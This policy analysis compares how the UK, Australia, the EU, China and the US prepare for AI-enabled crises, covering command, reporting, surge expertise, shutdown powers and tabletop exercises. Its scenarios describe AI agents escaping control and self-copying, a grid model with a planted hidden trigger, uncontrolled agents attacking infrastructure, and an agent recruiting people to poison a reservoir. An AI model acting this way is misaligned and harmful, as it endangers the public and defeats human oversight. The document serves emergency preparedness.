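On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, took some online services offline after finding a cyber incident. It called this a precaution and promised that regular payments would continue (*Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, 2026). By early December the department had restored the online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, though access was still intermittent. It said it had no evidence at that stage that customer data had been lost.

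Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the attack on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. He said that investigations were continuing, but that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate that this was an attack enabled using AI tools", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He was inferring this from how the attackers behaved. The Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that the authorities had not determined who was responsible. The government had not publicly identified the tools either, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating Burnham's assessment as a final forensic finding.

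Other reports make his assessment plausible. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that attackers had no new abilities and were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but were working faster, more persistently and at lower cost. If so, departments need the same defences as before but will have less time to use them.

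Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review at the department, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also announced the AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. That sounds like a policy committee, so COBR would presumably still run the emergency response. But British planning has lacked a body that can order a joint plan for AI incidents and settle the departments' objections to it. The new committee could do both, because its chair is the one minister whom the others cannot easily overrule.

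The attack also exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under the rules for essential services, but the government had promised only to review whether its own services should be covered. Under the bill as it stood, a water company would have to report an attack like this one within 24 hours, but the benefits department would not. The duty to report would also fall on the organisation attacked, but in the Medicare breach the AI developer knew first.

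Before the attack, a House of Lords committee had called the government's resilience plans outdated and asked for a cabinet minister whose only job would be national resilience. IT Pro's *DWP cyber attack* dates the committee's report to 16 November. Such a minister might do more for crisis planning than an AI minister, who also has to promote an industry. But the prime minister would still have to settle disputes between the resilience minister and colleagues of equal rank.

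### Australia: a cyber plan or an AI plan?

Australia already has a crisis framework with a default coordinator, and the government committed in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to handling AI incidents within it. In response, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on large-scale risks, argued in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that officials would then fall back on the cyber plan, which would often be the wrong one.

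Grundy and Sadler argue that some AI-enabled crises do not fit Australia's definition of a cyber incident, which is an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches somebody through making a biological weapon affects none of these. A model that escapes its operator and copies itself may do harm through its own behaviour without anyone having compromised a system. They warn that officials who treat such cases as cyber incidents may summon the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions.

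One proposal is for Australia's crisis management framework to list AI incidents as a separate hazard with its own plan. The plan would set out the available steps, such as restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version or asking a data centre to stop running it. For each step, it would name who can authorise it and what else would stop working. If hospitals had built their appointment systems on the model, for example, the health department would need to know before anyone paused it. The plan would also introduce AI companies and data centres to the National Coordination Mechanism, the forum that brings organisations outside government into a crisis response, since most of them have never dealt with it.

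The gap in the law concerns those same companies. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act gives the government a regular relationship with the operators of power grids, ports and hospitals, but Grundy and Sadler find that it does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk. The act covers data storage and processing mainly when the customer is a government or another critical operator, so a data centre that rents chips to a foreign AI developer could fall outside it. Good Ancestors wants a review to bring such firms clearly within the act's rules on managing risk and sharing information and, where relevant, its emergency provisions.

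The Medicare breach, which happened after Grundy and Sadler wrote, supports the argument about relationships better than the one about definitions. The breach fitted the definition of a cyber incident, but word of it was still slow to reach the national cyber coordinator. Grundy and Sadler also overstate how unclear it is who would lead, because the National Emergency Management Agency coordinates any crisis that is not on the list. But officials have to recognise a crisis as new before they hand it to that agency, and one that begins with suspicious network traffic will look like hacking.

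The inquiry that the Albanese government ordered after the breach did not add AI to the list of hazards or change the infrastructure law, but it could lead to both.

### The European Union: regulators without a crisis command

The EU has gone furthest in writing duties for AI companies into law. Under its AI Act, responsibility for handling a serious incident that crosses borders depends on the product. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. A national regulator called a market surveillance authority is mainly responsible for those involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that dispatches ambulances.

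If dispatch software from one supplier fails in Belgium and France on the same night, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier to report to the authorities in both countries within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Each authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. If the Belgian authority then finds that the software breaks the rules and withdraws it, other member states have three months to object. If one does, the Commission can take up to six months to decide whether Belgium was right. In late 2026 most of the act's obligations for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so nobody had tried this procedure in a real emergency.

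The AI Office has a shorter process. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If thieves copied a model's weights, a developer that had signed the voluntary code of practice would have five days to report the theft. Five days is short for a regulatory deadline, but the four departments in the opening example had to act over a weekend.

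These procedures come from product safety law, which works well for faulty appliances and tolerably for faulty software. They do not give the AI Office authority over police forces, finance ministries or armies. The act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. In a large emergency, governments would use the Council's political crisis arrangements, under which the country holding the rotating presidency brings the others together. A separate network of national cyber authorities would help if the emergency involved hacking. The AI Office would be a valuable source of evidence for both groups, but they would have to invite it.

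### China: AI on the national list

Grundy and Sadler say China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. They report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and that national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

This shows that Chinese planners took the subject seriously before most others did, but it is not a joint plan in the sense used here. A general plan of this kind sorts emergencies into types and requires ministries and local governments to prepare for them, and Grundy and Sadler do not identify a body that would lead on AI. The most likely candidate is the Cyberspace Administration of China, because it coordinates responses to cyber incidents under a national plan from 2017. But an AI failure that caused an industrial accident might go to the Ministry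 of Emergency Management. Australian officials would have much the same difficulty deciding which body should lead.

China has two advantages. The Cyberspace Administration also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that ranks above the ministries, so it can get disputes settled above ministry level. China's reporting rules are also stricter than those elsewhere. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour.

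People may not obey such a rule. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, but local officials in Wuhan largely bypassed it in the first weeks of COVID-19. An engineer in any country who expects to be punished for a runaway AI agent has a similar reason to delay reporting it.

### The US-China incident channel

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States said both governments had agreed on the term "super intelligence". China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI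 cooperation*, 2026), and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

The definition of an incident matters more than the difference in names. Under the American guidance, an event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody. If Chinese officials report only events that cause serious damage, each side will think the other is hiding something.

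A channel would be most useful when one country's failed test looks like an attack on the other. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, American officials could have used the channel to say that nobody had ordered the attack. But they could have done so only after OpenAI told them what had happened, so the channel depends on each government's arrangements for hearing from its own companies.

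A crisis channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical agencies might survive a quarrel better than one between defence ministers, because refusing to talk to engineers is a weaker form of protest.

### Chatham House's case for agreeing protocols in advance

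Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks governments should draft agreements on global AI rules now and keep them ready, as well as preparing a telephone line. Its *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) starts from the pessimistic view that rapid progress on these rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when ministers will have no time to negotiate from scratch.

Chatham House sets three conditions for such a draft. States must already agree on its scope, main obligations and technical language. It must come in parts, so that governments can use the ones that fit the crisis. It must also rely on existing enforcement bodies. Governments would also agree on "red lines" that start a set procedure when crossed. A protocol on stolen models, for instance, could oblige any country to preserve evidence on a named server within hours of a request, and leave arguments about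 blame for later. In the example of the stolen model, the foreign department would then spend its six hours invoking an existing obligation rather than asking for voluntary help.

Governments need matching arrangements at home. Chatham House proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger is met, subject to court and public scrutiny. It also wants AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crises and to host rapid-response teams from allied countries, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. But the American institute receives only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one's budget, according to the Associated Press.

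Chatham House cites as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases and drew on a text that American negotiators had drafted years earlier. The amendment shows the value of having a draft ready when governments are willing to act, but no sudden emergency forced the decision. The Chernobyl accident is a closer parallel. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive leaks. The guidelines did not prevent the Soviet Union from keeping silent for two days after the reactor exploded in April 1986. But negotiators then used them to write a binding convention on early notification, which states adopted that September. An AI protocol drafted now might likewise fail in the first crisis but be ready for use by the second.

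The proposal is weakest on relations between rivals. China does not belong to the network of safety institutes, and Chatham House itself thinks teams of allies are the most feasible start. Burnham hopes to reach beyond allies through the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" whose terms include prompt incident reporting by developers. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so an agreement limited to incident reporting may have a better chance of being adopted than one that restricts AI development.

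### Lead, plan, reporting and exercises

The arrangements announced or published by early December 2026 compare as follows.

| | Named lead | Written plan | Duty to report | Exercise held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None announced for incidents involving AI agents | In preparation | Not yet law | None among the autumn announcements |
| Australia | The cyber coordinator for hacking, the emergency agency for unlisted hazards | Cyber plan and general framework | Infrastructure operators report critical cyber incidents within 12 hours | National programme, to which Good Ancestors wants AI scenarios added |
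| European Union | The AI Office or national regulators, but no overall crisis lead | Regulatory procedures and general crisis arrangements | Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents | Regular cyber exercises |
| China | Unclear for AI, the Cyberspace Administration for cyber incidents | General plan that reportedly lists AI | Infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents within an hour | Ministries and provinces must rehearse the cyber plan every year |
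| US-China channel | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Governments may have secret plans and exercises, so the table probably understates their readiness, but it shows how much they still rely on cyber arrangements. In Australia and China the duty to report falls mainly on the organisation under attack, which in 2026 was often the last to understand what had happened. The EU requires the developer to report, but usually only after serious harm. If a government had required developers to report, as the EU does, and had used the American definition of a control incident, it would have heard about the Medicare breach weeks earlier.

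It would then need someone to receive the report and act on it. Naming that person is cheaper than anything else in the table and requires no new law in Britain, where the prime minister can already decide which department leads. It would still be difficult because three ministers and two agencies share the work, and four of the five would have to accept a supporting role.

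## Where would the experts and legal powers come from?

Whoever leads the response to an AI-enabled crisis needs people who understand the system involved and the legal power to act. Suppose a plan gives the energy department one day to find out whether someone has tampered with the AI software that protects the power grid. If the department has nobody who can examine the software, it will miss the deadline. If it finds a problem but has no legal power over the grid's operators, it can only ask them to act.

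### Seven crises and a small pool of specialists

The grid example comes from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote in 2025 with the research programme Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. Surge capacity means outside experts whom a government can bring in within days because it has arranged their clearances and contracts beforehand. In the study's scenario, American grid operators rely on an AI model to spot cyberattacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate, but the model's output shows no problem, and it no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. The operators suspect that a foreign state has planted a hidden trigger in the model. They can't shut the model down at once without disrupting the grid, so outside experts would have to look for the trigger and design a manual override while the power stays on.

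The other six scenarios are just as varied. A military warning system skips a required check by two human analysts and raises unreliable alarms. A company's public model works out classified facts about spy satellites from open sources. An AI espionage agent built by American intelligence escapes during a test and copies itself across networks. Hackers publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design. In another scenario, an attacker gets a model to help create a new pathogen. In the last, a drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to recruit people online to put it in a reservoir.

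The researchers surveyed practitioners for ideas and kept only scenarios in which AI specialists would make a substantial difference, so the list can't show how often a government would need such specialists. It is better evidence of how many different skills a response might require.

Few people with those skills work for the government. At the time of the study, NIST's AI centre had just over 20 staff, while the leading AI companies employed hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The best-paid researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, which no civil service pay scale allows. The study also argues that permanent staff would fall behind, because the newest knowledge is mostly inside the companies. This is a good argument for borrowing specialists, but a department still needs some of its own to direct the borrowed ones and judge their advice.

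### From request to first day

American agencies have three main ways to hire an expert for a short period without an open competition. They can borrow one from a university or non-profit, but not from a company, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. They can appoint a consultant from anywhere, but consultants may not do the work of regular employees. They can also use a set of exceptions called Schedule A, which has fewer restrictions. One of these exceptions, for critical hiring needs, might bring someone in within days or a couple of weeks, but that person can serve only 60 days in a year.

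| Step | Where the time goes | What an agency can do before a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the expert | Hiring managers may not know which skills they need or how to judge them | List its own specialists and identify outside ones |
| Make the appointment | Typically three to six months, and up to a year for a loan from a university or non-profit | Sign agreements that take effect on request |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Ethics lawyers review shares, salary and ties to an employer | Review these in advance and agree what the person may not work on |
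| Grant a clearance | Several months for Secret, and six months to more than a year for Top Secret with access to the most restricted intelligence | Clear the person and keep the clearance current |
| Start work | A few weeks for a badge, a computer and access to files | Prepare accounts and train the person |

Some of these steps overlap, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of their times, but a single clearance can take longer than the whole emergency. An interim clearance can save several months, though some agencies restrict its holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. An expert cleared by one agency may also wait weeks or months for another to accept the clearance. Foreign citizens cannot get a clearance, which excludes many of the researchers at American AI companies.

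An agency can avoid most of this delay by doing the paperwork before it needs the person. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners propose appointing and clearing experts in advance, then having them stay in their ordinary jobs on "zero-hour" status until the government calls them.

### What has happened to the American reserve?

The study's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Members would receive government pay when called up, and their employers would make up the difference where the law allows. Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are particularly prone to confusion, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. To prevent this, corps members would train together, perhaps twice a year.

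The researchers could not find an ideal place in government for the corps. A White House office would attract good people but might not survive a change of president. The Energy Department has plenty of scientists, but emergency response isn't its main job. Homeland Security has the emergency experience, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it.

Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve in coordination with Homeland Security. OPM could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone. The memorandum doesn't set a size, a budget or a date for the reserve to be ready, or name the official who could call it up. OPM does not appear to have published a membership list or a call-up procedure by early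 December, so planners should not yet count on the reserve.

Small Wars Journal (2026) expects the reserve to have trouble with clearances, intellectual property and pay, and calls it "novel and untested", though the idea has precedents. Since the 1950s American law has provided for a National Defense Executive Reserve of private-sector experts who would train to fill government posts in an emergency. It has long been mostly dormant, which suggests that a reserve can exist in law for decades without being usable. Estonia has had more success with a volunteer cyber unit in its Defence League, whose members practise together.

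OPM has made more visible progress with ordinary recruitment. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) describes a programme that aimed to hire 1,000 technologists by the end of March 2026, at salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), counted 1,829 qualified technology candidates whom agencies could hire at once, though few are likely to be specialists in advanced AI. More than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025.

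A reserve would not make up for CISA's loss of about a third of its staff. If fifty reservists arrived during an attack on the grid, CISA staff would have to brief them, connect them to the right systems and introduce them to the power companies. With fewer staff to do this, the agency can absorb fewer outsiders. The fellowship that Horizon launched in June to move experts into federal offices quickly might therefore help more on the first day of a crisis than a larger reserve with no staff available to receive it.

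### When the expert works for the company involved

The people who best understand a model usually work for its developer and own shares in the company. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. An engineer on loan to the government from OpenAI could help a hospital recover from an unrelated attack, but generally could not help decide whether OpenAI must switch off its agents.

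Agencies can soften some of the other rules by appointing experts as "special government employees", who serve for no more than 130 days a year. These experts may keep their company salary, so they can afford the work, but the criminal rule still applies. Agencies can also grant waivers case by case, or keep an expert away from certain files and decisions. Hiring an expert through a contractor avoids many of the rules for employees, but doesn't remove the temptation to favour an employer.

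The Institute for Law & AI and its partners point out that a developer whose model is implicated has its own interest in joining the response, because doing so could limit the damage to its reputation. It might also refuse to lend its best engineers when it needs them itself. If the government borrows staff from a competitor instead, they might see the developer's trade secrets, and they would gain if the government treated their rival harshly.

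A plan can reduce these conflicts by keeping the developer's engineers outside the government team. The engineers would explain the model and hand over evidence, and experts from national laboratories, universities or non-profits would check what the engineers said. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE are a good source of experts, because more of their staff already have clearances. Outsiders will know the model less well than its builders, but they can still notice when the builders' explanation doesn't match the logs.

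### What American law would allow

The experts who find the cause of a crisis may have no authority to stop it. For that authority, American officials would have to choose among several older laws, none of which Congress wrote for AI.

| Law | What it would allow | What it would not clearly allow |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting a government order for computing power ahead of other customers' orders | Forcing engineers to work for the government, or ordering a company to stop running a model |
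| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Freezing the assets of foreigners who helped to steal a model, and banning Americans from renting them chips | Acting against a threat with no foreign source |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring a licence before technology leaves the country or reaches a foreign citizen | Recovering a copy already abroad, or stopping a model's use by Americans at home |
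| Stafford Act (1988) | Sending money, supplies and federal staff to states after a blackout | Giving orders to an AI company |

The Defense Production Act also gives competitors some protection from antitrust law if they plan together under a voluntary agreement supervised by the government, as medical suppliers did during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI developers could use such an agreement to decide in advance how to warn one another about an escaped agent. Joe Biden relied on the act to require developers to report safety tests in 2023. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so planners need to check that the parts they rely on are still in force.

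The economic emergency law suits the stolen model better. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Barack Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have renewed it, so the Treasury could act quickly against a foreign thief. But the law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges cited that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A company might argue that the exemption also covers model weights.

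Disaster law is easier to use. The president can declare an emergency under the Stafford Act whatever the cause, so a declaration could cover an AI failure that cut off power to three states, though a governor normally has to ask first. The larger category of "major disaster" would be harder to use without a fire, flood or explosion, because the act defines it mainly in terms of physical events.

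The gap is clearest when an American company's agent attacks an American target and the company won't stop it. None of the four laws plainly lets an official order a shutdown. A president could claim wider powers over communications networks during a war or the threat of one, but a failed test would not meet that condition. Prosecutors could go to court, as they did in 2021, when a judge let the FBI remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked Microsoft email servers without asking their owners first. The company is also unlikely to refuse, since it would face lawsuits and possibly charges. It is more likely to take two days to find the right agent, and a new legal power would not speed up that search.

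### Export controls on a model

According to Horizon, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to one advanced AI model, with support from its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's earlier AI controls had focused on chips and the machines that make them. Horizon gives only a short account and does not name the model or the legal instrument, so the account is weak evidence of how the restriction worked.

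Commerce can require an export licence for a product most quickly by sending the company a letter, which needs no published rule and can take effect immediately. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had used such a letter to require a licence for its H20 chip. Commerce may have done the same with the model, but this is an inference from its usual practice.

Models are harder to control this way than chips. A chip has to cross a border, but a foreign customer can use a model over the internet while its weights stay on an American server. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated such remote use as an export of the software, so a company might dispute a restriction on it. The company's options would be limited, though, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agencies' decisions.

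The June action suggests that Washington can restrict a model within weeks and without a new law. In a crisis, such a restriction could stop a foreign group from using an American company's service, but it could also cut off allies who use the same model to find flaws in their hospitals' software. A joint plan should therefore give the State Department a chance to object before Commerce acts.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

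British ministers have a broader emergency power than American officials. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary laws if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Human welfare includes supplies of money, food and energy, as well as communications and health services, so a long blackout could qualify whatever its cause.

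The monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister does if waiting would cause serious damage. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including confiscating property and banning particular activities. On a plain reading, ministers could order a data centre near London, but not one in Virginia, to stop running a model that was attacking the grid.

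These powers are untested. Ministers did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new act instead. The threshold for using them is also high, and an incident like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would fall far short of it.

### The dispute over a shutdown power

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the state a legal way to intervene if an AI model malfunctioned, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). He called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and said the government lacked a clear statutory power to order a shutdown.

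The government rejected the idea. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government put the main responsibility for safety on the companies, though officials said they were considering further targeted measures. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force similarly said in October that there was "no magical kill switch" (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

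The government is right about models that run abroad. A British order would not reach a thief's copy in another country, and blocking British users would only take away a tool that defenders might need. But this argument is stronger against banning AI than against stopping one malfunctioning system. Kupor was also talking about slowing down the whole technology. If the agent attacking a British hospital were running in a British data centre, an order to that data centre could help a great deal, whatever people did elsewhere.

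Clement-Jones's case depends heavily on the word "clear". The 2004 act probably gives ministers the power he wants in the gravest emergencies, but lawyers would have to draft the regulations while the agent was still running. The bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would also let ministers direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, on national security grounds. The gap is therefore narrower than he suggests, and consists mainly of serious malfunctions that fall short of a national emergency or don't threaten national security.

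A stronger objection is that a shutdown can do more harm than the malfunction, as it might in the power grid scenario. Ministers would need people who knew the model to advise them on which would be worse. LBC, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had made Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to vetted American organisations and withheld it from Britain's AI Security Institute. If that model malfunctioned in Britain, a minister deciding whether to shut it down might have only the developer's advice.

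### Safeguards for emergency powers

The British act is a better model for limiting emergency powers than American practice. Emergency regulations must be proportionate and cannot amend the Human Rights Act. They lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. An American national emergency lasts a year, but the president can renew it, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has outlasted seven presidencies. Congress usually needs enough votes to override a veto to end an emergency early.

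A power to shut down an AI system could have tighter limits than either. An order could name one system and one site, and expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Before signing, the minister would have to ask which hospitals or utilities depended on the system. The operator would have to preserve the logs and the model, because investigators would need them and the company might later want to prove that the order was a mistake. Parliament would receive the reasons in writing, with secret parts removed if necessary, and a company that had done nothing wrong could claim compensation.

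An independent check of the facts is the hardest safeguard to provide. The Cato Institute's demand for verifiable findings is sensible if the government has a few days. If it has only an hour, it may have to pause the system first and check afterwards, which is another reason to make the first order short. Either way, someone outside the company must be able to read the logs. A government without such experts would have to trust the company or shut the system down without knowing whether the danger was real.

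## What do exercises reveal about plans for AI crises?

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis. This is the usual way for a government to find out, before an emergency, whether it has anyone who can read an AI company's logs and whether that person knows whom to call. Each exercise takes a day or less, so departments can hold many. Getting anyone to fix the problems that exercises uncover has been harder.

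### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers first set objectives, which work best as questions with a clear answer, such as whether the energy department could get a developer's logs within six hours. An objective like "improve cooperation on AI" is too vague to test. The organisers then choose the players, ideally people who would do the same jobs in a real emergency, because a junior stand-in can't show what a minister would refuse to sign.

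A facilitator describes the opening situation and introduces new events, which planners call "injects", at set times. For example, the players may learn at 10:00 that a power station has gone offline, at 10:20 that a newspaper has the story, and at 11:00 that the developer's lawyer wants every request in writing. Each inject should force a decision relevant to one of the exercise's objectives. Note-takers record who made each decision, what information they had, and any disagreement about whose decision it was.

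After an exercise, the organisers write an after-action report. The exercise is useful only if a named official then fixes each gap by a set date and a later exercise tests the fix. Several American agencies require such reports from the health bodies they fund or oversee. But there is no standard method for writing them, and the National Academies list worries about legal liability among the barriers to insight.

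Tabletop exercises are good at exposing unclear roles and missing powers. If two officials both claim a decision, or neither does, everyone in the room notices. Larger exercises, in which people work from their own desks with their real phones and email, can also show that a contact number no longer works.

No exercise reliably shows how people act under real pressure, because the players know that nobody will die and that the exercise will end on schedule. An official who agrees during an exercise to let another department take charge may refuse in a real crisis, when the minister is angry and the first reports are wrong. A smooth exercise also reveals less about a plan than one that goes badly, because the organisers chose the scenario and may have left out the hardest part.

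### Cygnus: what Britain learned in 2016

The UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, more than 950 people took part. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The scenario began in week seven of a pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths, with a vaccine ordered but not yet available. Most participants worked from their usual offices, and ministers and officials held four simulated COBR meetings.

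The evaluators thought the command arrangements were basically sound, but they concluded that British plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. They drew 22 lessons. Some organisations had planned in isolation, and nobody had an overview of all the plans. The national strategy referred to bodies that no longer existed, and some procedures existed only in the memories of people who had worked on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could take the patients hospitals planned to move out.

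Another lesson was that local partnerships relied on a few specialists, for example in managing large numbers of deaths, and might not address a subject at all if its specialist was absent. Public Health England could send staff to eight partnerships for three days, but in a real pandemic every partnership in the country would want them at once. Few people can examine an advanced AI model, so there would be a similar shortage if several departments needed them in the same week.

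Legal preparation was the clearest improvement. Players had listed the rules they would want to relax in a pandemic. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* reports that the results were said to have led ministers to draft emergency legislation, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill of March 2020. Parliament passed it within a week.

Sources disagree about how much else changed. In UK Government's *Annex A*, a note on the exercise, the government says it accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. Lambert's *Video shows key UK official* repeats the New Statesman's earlier report that the plans had failed the test and yet "were not rewritten or revised". In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*, dated June 2020, officials matched each lesson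 with later work by boards and departments. This supports the government's claim that it acted, but some of that work may never have been finished. The pandemic flu board, one of the bodies in the document, stalled when the government moved its officials to Brexit planning.

The problem with social care returned in March 2020, when hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes, at first without testing all of them for the virus. Care home managers could not have read the Cygnus report's warning, because the government kept the report secret until someone leaked it that spring.

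Cygnus could not have revealed the lack of large-scale testing and contact tracing. The virus was already everywhere by week seven of the scenario, so players did not have to consider whether Britain could slow its early spread. The exercise was meant to test the influenza strategy, but the organisers had built the strategy's main assumption into the scenario.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to REHIS, a Scottish environmental health body. The Inquiry also recommended that governments publish what they learn from exercises. In June 2025, the UK Government reported on its progress with both.

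### Crimson Contagion: five months' warning

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, from 13 to 16 August 2019. The players included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the National Security Council, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu spread from person to person around the world.

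HHS was the lead department but found it had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It also expected to need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and did not have the money. HHS and FEMA kept their information in different computer systems and each sent briefings to the White House, which left people unsure which briefings were official. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and imports would not fill the gap because other countries would be buying them too.

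HHS completed its report in January 2020, as the coronavirus was spreading. Neither HHS nor FEMA managed to act on its findings before the pandemic response began, according to GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021). They made some corrections during the emergency. On 13 March they issued an adapted plan that set out how the government would work under either HHS or FEMA. Donald Trump declared an emergency under the Stafford Act the same day, which opened a FEMA fund that HHS had expected to be unavailable.

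Other problems recurred. Officials from eight of the ten states that GAO interviewed described poor coordination between health and emergency officials early in the pandemic, particularly over supplies. All ten reported trouble with information, a category that included inconsistent federal guidance. Ten states can't represent the whole country, but their complaints were much the same as those players had made in the exercise the previous August.

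Five months was too short to build mask factories, but the coordination problems were much older. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. In a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, it found 155 problems that affected more than one department, and about two-thirds of them concerned coordinating the response or managing information. Departments did not routinely review the results together, so the same problem could recur in one exercise after another.

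Both countries had rehearsed for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. The exercises' findings about roles, money and supplies still held, because they depended little on the type of virus. An exercise on AI can also be useful even if its scenario never happens. It may show that two departments both believe they are in charge, which would matter in almost any crisis. But it won't reveal that the government lacks a tool if the scenario doesn't require that tool.

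### RAND's "Day After" games

The American research organisation RAND has run many exercises on AI crises. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 sessions in about a year, based on nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser.

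*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that RAND held from spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

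The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait, but if it was an uncontrolled AI agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense in either case, including strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

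Players also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but didn't know which those were or how to arrange the shutdown with the companies that ran them. In two of the games, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

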